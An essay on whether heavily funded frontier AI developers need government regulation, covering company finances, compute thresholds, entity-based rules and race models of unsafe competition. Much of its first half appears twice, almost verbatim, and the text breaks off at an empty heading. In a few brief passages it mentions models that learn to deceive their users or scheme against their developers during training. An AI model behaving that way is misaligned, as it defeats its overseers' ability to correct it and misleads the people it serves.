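# Whether Heavily Funded Private Development of Frontier AI Needs Government Regulation

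## Who builds frontier AI, what it costs, and what regulation means

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The leading developers at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, xAI (owned by SpaceX) and some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, work at or near the same level. Private capital pays for almost all of this work. People disagree about whether governments should impose legal requirements on these companies.

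Supporters of binding rules mostly argue that AI companies put outsiders at risk without their consent. Opponents reply that regulators understand the technology too poorly to write good rules, or that strict rules would slow careful developers and let less careful ones dominate. A smaller group believes that AI will or should take humanity's leading place in the world, and some of its members conclude that the state should not interfere. Much of the argument depends on how much money is involved and whose it is.

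### The companies and their money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discloses more about its finances than most young AI companies because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

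Its revenue has grown at a similar pace. According to the investor research site Sacra, which draws on the company's filings, Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, or about 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The company has little freedom to cut this expense if business turns bad because, according to its prospectus, it largely cannot cancel its computing contracts (Dina, *'We must pay Google the difference'*, 2026).

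OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns less than Anthropic and loses far more. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It also has higher capital spending, since it tends to buy chips and servers while Anthropic rents them. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter and annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Investors are still putting in money, though less eagerly than before. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the latest round, and Landymore cites a report that the company was struggling to close a $20 billion round.

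The other developers' costs are harder to estimate. Google and Meta can pay for AI from advertising profits, so their financial results do not show separately what a frontier model costs them. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its own public offering in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), but it also needs that money for rockets and satellites.

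Cost matters to the dispute first because it limits how many companies can build frontier AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms build them. (Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper; Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.) Governments can police ten companies with auditors and registered offices much more easily than an activity that anyone can take up at home.

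It also matters because investors expect their money back. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. That duty is weaker than a duty to put safety first. Several of the new shareholders also sell chips or cloud computing, so they can profit from the company's purchases as well as from their shares, although their class of share carries no ordinary vote. And a developer that must pay for computing whether or not it uses it loses money every month it holds back a finished model. These pressures have made caution more expensive, but they don't prove that investors' money makes a company reckless, since a company worth $1.5 trillion also has a great deal to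 lose from a disaster.

### Three distinctions

From here on, regulation means rules that the state can enforce. Laws that fit this definition can have almost nothing in common, and three distinctions help to sort them. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a good test case for all three. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed it, the legislature passed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarize the final text, it would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and let the state's attorney general sue for damages when a failure to comply caused one.

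Binding rules differ from voluntary ones in who can change them and what happens if a company ignores them. Developers had begun writing safety plans voluntarily before SB 1047 existed, and a voluntary plan could have the same wording as a compulsory one. But a company can rewrite a voluntary plan whenever it becomes inconvenient, and it risks at most some embarrassment for changing or ignoring it. Under SB 1047, a company that ignored its plan could have been taken to court.

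Another distinction is between rules that apply before harm and rules that apply after it. A company required to submit a safety plan must do so even if nothing ever goes wrong. Damages apply only after harm, and they influence a company's earlier conduct only to the extent that it expects to be caught and made to pay. SB 1047 included both kinds of rule, as does traffic law, which requires a driving license and also makes careless drivers pay for the crashes they cause. The distinction is therefore more useful for classifying the parts of a law than whole laws. It matters most for harms so large that no payment could put them right.

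The remaining distinction is whether a law targets the model, the company that makes it, or the way somebody uses it. SB 1047's duties fell on companies, but only on those that had trained a model above a certain size, so a property of the model determined who was covered. A law's trigger (the fact that brings someone under it) differs from its substance (what that person must then do), and many disagreements about "regulating models" are only about the trigger.

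Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, as their example of a law that regulates how people use AI rather than the technology itself. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods. They object that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their deeper objection is that use-based rules put the duty on the wrong party when a model acquires a tendency to deceive people during training, since its users are badly placed to notice and may be the ones it deceives. That seems right for dangers built into the model, but, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, it doesn't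 weaken the case for use-based rules on hiring or lending.

### Counting operations

A law meant to cover only heavily funded developers must define them in terms a court can apply, and the word "frontier" is too ambiguous to do that alone. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the question in 2023, noted that it can mean either the models that are more advanced than any built before, a group that changes every few months, or all models above a fixed level of risk, a group that grows to include models far behind the best. They thought the first sense more workable for a statute, but most legislators have used a fixed number.

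The number counts training compute, the total of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (The same letters also serve for operations per second, the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse. The legal thresholds count the total.) Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. Running the model forward to predict the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens,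 therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26, and California's 2025 law uses the same figure, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The example is twelve times the European threshold but only a fifth above the Californian one. Training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10^25, below the Californian threshold, though the model would probably be almost as good. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case N should count only the active ones. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the total would drop to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

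If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (round figures for illustration), the training run in the example takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million. Most universities cannot afford that. It is also less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months, because developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. If the price of computing fell tenfold, the same run would cost $17 million, and a fixed threshold of operations would begin to cover companies that are not heavily funded. Critics of SB 1047 made this complaint, and an amendment added a second condition, that the computing for the training run must cost at least $100 million.

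The case for regulating AI models by the number of operations used to train them is still respectable. Toner and Fist point out that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, that officials can define and check it fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. They worried, however, that strict duties would tempt companies to manipulate their compute counts. Similarly, American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and people split their payments into smaller ones to avoid scrutiny.

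Lawmakers can also set thresholds based on a company's finances. Revenue is easy to audit, and California's 2025 law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million a year. But a startup that has raised several billion dollars and sold nothing would fall below any revenue threshold, however capable its model. A revenue test also works only alongside a test of what the company does, since a supermarket chain would easily exceed the threshold. A test based on research spending would cover the startup, and it is a more natural fit for a rule about heavily funded development because it measures the money going into development rather than the money coming from sales.

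### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using developers' spending to determine who is regulated. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and much of the paper explains why they prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on the number of computing operations.

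Supporters of the 10^26 threshold chose it to capture the generation of models that would follow GPT-4, on the assumption that the next gains would come from larger training runs. No research showed that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to reason at length before it answered. Its performance improved when it had more time to reason, but the threshold didn't count that computing because it happened after training. The smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

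Training compute has also become harder to count. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to generate that text counts toward the total. They would face the same question about runs that crash and restart from an earlier point, and about models that keep learning after release. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a cheap new model because a covered AI system discovered its more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have too many possible answers, and that different states would choose different ones. In the worked example, where a fifth of the total separates a covered model from an exempt one, any of these choices could determine whether the model is covered.

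A legislature might regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability, instead of relying on the proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly reply that such a law would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities, which seems to me the best argument in the paper. The public learns most of what it knows about the risks of frontier models from the companies' own tests, and a company that could come under the law by finding something alarming would have good reason to test less.

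## Who builds frontier AI, what it costs, and what regulation means

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The leading developers at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, which is owned by the rocket company SpaceX, work at or near the same level, as do some Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Private capital funds almost all of this work. People disagree about whether governments should impose legally binding rules on these companies.

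Those who want binding rules mostly argue that the companies put outsiders at risk without their consent. Opponents reply that regulators understand the technology too poorly to write good rules, or that strict rules would slow careful developers and leave the work to less careful ones. A smaller group believes that AI will take humanity's leading place in the world, or ought to, and some of them conclude that the state should not interfere. Much of the argument depends on how much money the work takes and whose money it is.

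### The companies and their money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is unusually open about its finances for a young AI company because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

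Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to the investor research site Sacra, which draws on the company's filings. Computing expense for the first half of 2026 was about 55% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company has little freedom to cut this expense if business worsens, because it largely cannot cancel its computing contracts, as Dina (2026) reported from the prospectus in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

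OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns less than Anthropic and loses far more. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026), and its capital spending is higher because it tends to buy chips and servers where Anthropic rents them. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter and annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Investors are still putting money in, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), though Landymore cites a report that the company was struggling to close a $20 billion round.

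The other developers' spending on frontier AI is harder to estimate. Google and Meta can pay for AI from advertising profits, and their financial results do not show separately what a frontier model costs them. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its own public offering in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), but it also has rockets and satellites to fund.

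The cost of building frontier AI matters to the debate over regulation because it limits how many companies can do it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms that build them at five to ten. (Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.) Governments can regulate a few companies with auditors and registered offices much more easily than an activity anyone can take up at home.

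Investors also expect a return. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. That duty is weaker than a duty to put safety first. Several of the new shareholders also sell chips or cloud computing, so they gain a second time when the company buys more of either, although the shares they bought carry no ordinary vote. And a developer that must pay for computing whether or not it uses it loses money every month it holds back a finished model. Investors' money therefore makes delay expensive, but none of this proves that it makes a company reckless, since a company worth $1.5 trillion also has a great deal to lose from a disaster.

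### Three distinctions

Regulation means rules that the state can enforce, as distinct from pledges that companies make. Such rules can have almost nothing in common, and three distinctions help to sort them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a good test for all three. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed it and the legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it that September. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarize the final text, it would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have given developers a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and let the state's attorney general sue for damages if a developer's failure to comply caused a critical harm.

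Safety rules for AI developers can be binding or voluntary. Developers had begun to write their own safety plans before SB 1047 existed, and a voluntary plan could match a compulsory one word for word. But a company can rewrite a voluntary plan whenever it becomes inconvenient, and at worst it suffers some embarrassment for changing or ignoring it. Under SB 1047, a company that ignored its plan could have been taken to court.

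Another distinction is between rules that apply before harm and rules that apply after it. A company required to submit a safety plan has to comply even if nothing goes wrong. Damages apply afterwards, and influence a company's earlier conduct only to the extent that it expects a court to make it pay. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule, as does traffic law, which requires a driving license and also makes careless drivers pay for crashes. The distinction therefore works better for classifying parts of a law than whole laws. It matters most for harms so large that no payment could put them right.

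The remaining distinction is whether regulation targets the model, the company that makes it, or how someone uses it. SB 1047's duties fell on companies, but only those that had trained a model above a certain size, so a property of the model decided whom the law covered. A law's trigger (the fact that brings someone under it) is therefore separate from its substance (what that person must then do), and many disagreements about "regulating models" are only about the trigger.

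Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a law aimed at use is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods. Such a law is appealing because it leaves the technology alone and regulates what people do with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their deeper objection is that if a model acquires a tendency to deceive people during training, its users are badly placed to notice and may be the ones it deceives, so a rule that applies only to use puts the duty on the wrong party. That seems right for dangers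 built into the model, but it does not weaken the case for some use-based rules on hiring or lending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept.

### Counting operations

A law aimed at heavily funded developers has to identify them in terms a court can apply, and the word "frontier" is too ambiguous to do that alone. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who drew on a series of workshops held in 2023, noted that it can mean either the models more advanced than any built before or every model above a fixed level of risk. The first group changes as the field advances, while the second grows until it includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable, but legislators have tended to use a fixed number.

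The number counts training compute, the total of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (Much the same letters also serve for operations per second, the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse. The legal thresholds count the total.) Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. Running the model forward to predict the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on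 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26, and California's later law of 2025 uses the same figure, while the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. The example is 12 times the European threshold but only 1.2 times the Californian one. With 16 trillion tokens instead of 20, it would come to 9.6 × 10^25 and fall below the Californian threshold, though the finished model would probably be almost as good. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the active ones. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the total for 20 trillion tokens would drop to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

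If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (round figures for illustration), the training run in the example takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million. Most universities can't afford that, but it is less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months, because developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and answering customers' daily queries. If the price of computing fell tenfold, the same run would cost $17 million, and a fixed computing threshold would begin to cover companies that nobody would call heavily funded. Critics of SB 1047 made this complaint, and legislators added a second condition, that the computing for the training run cost at least $100 million.

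The case for counting operations is still respectable. Toner and Fist point out that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, that officials can define and check it fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. They worried that strict duties would tempt companies to count their operations in ways that keep them under the threshold. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their payments into smaller ones to avoid being reported.

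Lawmakers can also base a threshold on a company's finances. Revenue is easy to audit, and California's 2025 law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a startup that has raised several billion dollars and sold nothing would fall below any revenue threshold, however capable its model, while a supermarket chain would exceed it. A revenue test therefore only works alside some test of what the company does. A threshold based on research spending would cover the startup, and it is a more natural fit for a rule about heavily funded development because it measures the money going into that development.

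### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their proposal on a spending threshold. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and devote much of the paper to explaining why they prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on computing operations.

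No research showed that models above the 10^26 threshold for training compute were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters meant it to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, and it made most sense if the next gains came from larger training runs. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to reason at length before answering. It performed better when given more time to think, but the threshold did not count computing used after training. The smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

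Training compute has also become harder to count. Developers train models on text that other models generated, and a statute would have to specify whether the total includes the compute used to generate that text, the compute from a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point, and the compute a model uses to continue learning after its release. If a covered AI system discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a cheap new model, the statute would also have to specify whether the new model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have too many possible answers, and that different states might well choose different ones. In the worked example, a fifth of the total separates a covered model from an exempt one, so any of these choices could determine whether the model is covered.

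If a legislature skipped the proxies and regulated any model that showed a dangerous ability, it would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. This is perhaps the best argument in the paper. A company would have good reason to test less if an alarming result brought it under the law, and the public relies heavily on the companies' own tests for what it knows about the risks of frontier models.

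Duties attached to single models also miss some risks. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also let two models interact, one that acts skillfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker one that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise many banks as institutions because a lapse in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. A frontier developer looks more like a bank because it changes its systems all the time. Under similar supervision, it might have to report regularly on any major new capability it finds in any of its systems, and nobody would need to decide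 when an altered model counts as a new one.

This determines who the law covers, but not what it requires of them. The same trigger could lead to a duty to publish test results or to something close to the supervision of a nuclear power plant, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between them.

A company could try to avoid regulation by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Courts and bank regulators have doctrines for treating connected firms as one, and the industry is so small that an attempt would be conspicuous. Deciding what counts as research is another difficulty, which the paper discusses less. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, and somebody has to divide the cost. In that respect, a threshold in dollars is no clearer than one in computing operations. The advantage of the dollar threshold, for now,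 is that Anthropic and OpenAI spend so much that any plausible division of the cost would leave them above it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that dangerous capabilities will spread. A much poorer company may later build what only the richest can build this year, at a fraction of the price, and a spending trigger will miss it. How much this counts against spending triggers in particular depends on why the later model is cheap. If chips have become cheaper, the poorer company still performs 10^26 operations, and a compute threshold covers it. If researchers have found better methods, the company also needs fewer operations, and both triggers can miss it.

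They concede that regulating the largest developers might not be adequate in a world where such capabilities had spread widely, and on how to govern the riskier systems behind the frontier they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They think strict limits on possessing capable models would threaten personal liberty and would be unlikely to work without close cooperation between states. They favor heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. But they maintain that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, since some dangers, such as a model that schemes against its developers during training, may be peculiar to the most advanced systems. This argument holds for those dangers but is weaker for help with a biological weapon, where the risk depends on the cheapest model that can give such help, whoever made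 it. In that case, rules for the largest developers mainly give the state early warning, because it learns what is coming from the first company to build it. How useful the warning is depends on how many months pass before the cheap versions arrive and whether anybody uses that time to prepare.

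## The argument from harm to outsiders

The usual case for binding rules on frontier developers has five premises:

1. Frontier AI can do very large harm.
2. Much of that harm would fall on people who neither build the models nor buy them.
3. Developers would not pay its full cost.
4. Competition punishes a developer that takes more care than its rivals.
5. Only the state can correct this.

Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it, and that whoever carries out the activity does not pay. Pollution is the standard example. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the idea to AI. When a court buys biased software to assess defendants before trial, the harm falls on the defendants rather than the court. A faulty AI system inside critical infrastructure could hurt a large part of society that never dealt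 with its maker. Future generations harmed by AI cannot sue anyone. The paper expects companies to spend too little on preventing such harms, even if nobody involved is wicked or foolish.

### A precaution the firm declines

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a model with a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. It could cut the chance to 1% by spending $30 billion. Society's expected loss would fall by 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the precaution is worth more than three times its price. But the firm cannot lose more than the $500 billion it has, so its own expected loss would fall by only 1% of that, or $5 billion, and it declines to spend the $30 billion.

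Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough relative to its worth. Here the harm is 20 times what the firm is worth, so the firm counts only a twentieth of it. Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, would count $15 billion and still decline. Only a firm worth $3 trillion would break even.

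Even these calculations overstate the firm's incentive to prevent a disaster, because they assume that a court would take everything the firm had. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company can't be made to pay for a harm unless the harm is traced to it. If the disaster came from a stolen model, or from several companies' systems acting together, the firm might expect to pay nothing.

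*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asked whether real developers are judgment-proof. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, considered a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much. Many of the startups probably could not, and Trout was unsure even about Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic is now worth 25 times as much, so it could very probably pay a $20 billion claim, but it is still doubtful whether it could pay a $10 trillion one.

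Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI differently if the law made each company keep $20 billion or $80 billion in cash against a major accident. The kind of ruin a company fears matters more. A company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit takes care, sometimes more than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of money or falling behind skimps on care. Trout thinks many AI startups are in the latter position.

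### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how falling behind affects safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

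Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all of them choose the same s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the only difference is whose AI it is. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

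se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Greater enmity (e) lowers safety because losing hurts more. Having more teams (n) also lowers safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by adding risk.

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The strongest team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

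If all capabilities are public, safety depends on Δ, the best team's lead over the second. The leader takes as much precaution as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, which gives s = Δ/e, again up to 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Two strong, closely matched teams are therefore very dangerous, although each would have been careful if it had known only its own strength.

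With μ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because it is then less likely that all of them are weak.

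Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the model can show whether a change raises or lowers safety, but not by how much. It does add to the worked example by showing that competition can lower safety even among developers that would bear all the harm from their own mistakes. The model has no outsiders to bear that harm, and a disaster leaves the teams with nothing, yet they still skimp on safety.

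*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence that people behave this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind also mattered. A game is weak evidence about how company leaders decide, but it suggests that putting more cautious people in charge would not be enough to prevent unsafe development.

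### Whether only the state can correct it

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why rivals who share a danger may not hold back together. Under investment theory, a company should normally wait when outcomes are volatile and mistakes are costly. But if a catastrophe would ruin every racer whoever caused it, a company does not escape by letting a rival go first, so the risk of catastrophe does not affect its decision. This argument is slightly too simple, because if each company's speed adds to the total danger, a company that slows down does make itself somewhat safer.

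*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a common rule for AI labs could reduce the risk of catastrophe. A lab that speeds up benefits from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of computing that each lab puts into making models more capable, the transition takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations.

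The common rule in this model maximizes the labs' joint payoff without counting anyone else's losses. The labs would therefore want the rule, provided it bound all of them. One lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Gan also tries to separate the two causes of the hurry. Removing the contest for commercial leadership before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. These shares are somewhat suspect because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. But if the contest does matter this much, making developers pay for the harm they cause would leave much of the problem unsolved.

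Fudenberg and Koh (2026) more directly challenge the claim that only the state can help. Their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down unaided. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race forever. If it is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without a government. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

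As a general claim, "only the state" is too strong. But the firms in the model respond only to the loss of their own profits, and the model leaves out any wider damage. The case for the state is strongest where a disaster would harm the public far more than it would harm the firms.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowledge about rivals was dangerous, because teams choose once and can use what they learn only to decide whether to gamble. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to match a rival's restraint or respond when the rival abandons it. Real developers release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely, so the newer model is the better guide. It also suggests a modest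 role for the state, which could require companies to disclose what they have built without telling them how fast to go.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the case for regulation, relies less on economics than on the nature of the technology. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, though being listed did not commit them to every claim. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that no developer can test for all of them, and that users keep finding ways around the safeguards on released models. Models can also spread beyond a developer's control. Within a week of Meta's announcement of LLaMA in 2023, people had posted it on several websites against Meta's terms. A dangerous ability that a developer overlooks could therefore soon reach criminals or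 hostile states, which no regulator can supervise. The paper concludes that rules must apply while a company is developing a model, not just when a hospital or bank uses it.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposes three building blocks: safety standards written by experts from inside and outside the industry, reporting duties that let regulators see what companies are developing, and a means of enforcement. Enforcement could range from published reprimands and fines to requiring a license before a company widely releases a model. The paper would reserve licenses for the riskiest work and suggests they might be excessive for the models of 2023, which did not yet seem to have the dangerous abilities it describes.

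Anderljung and colleagues say that voluntary self-regulation by companies is a useful first step but probably not enough. They give little argument for this, though the race models provide much of the missing reason. They acknowledged that they did not know how dangerous AI models would become, or how soon. They also worried that rules might drive companies abroad, entrench the largest ones or give governments a power they could abuse. Their scheme also relied on frontier training staying expensive, which it has so far.

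### How far to trust the risk estimates

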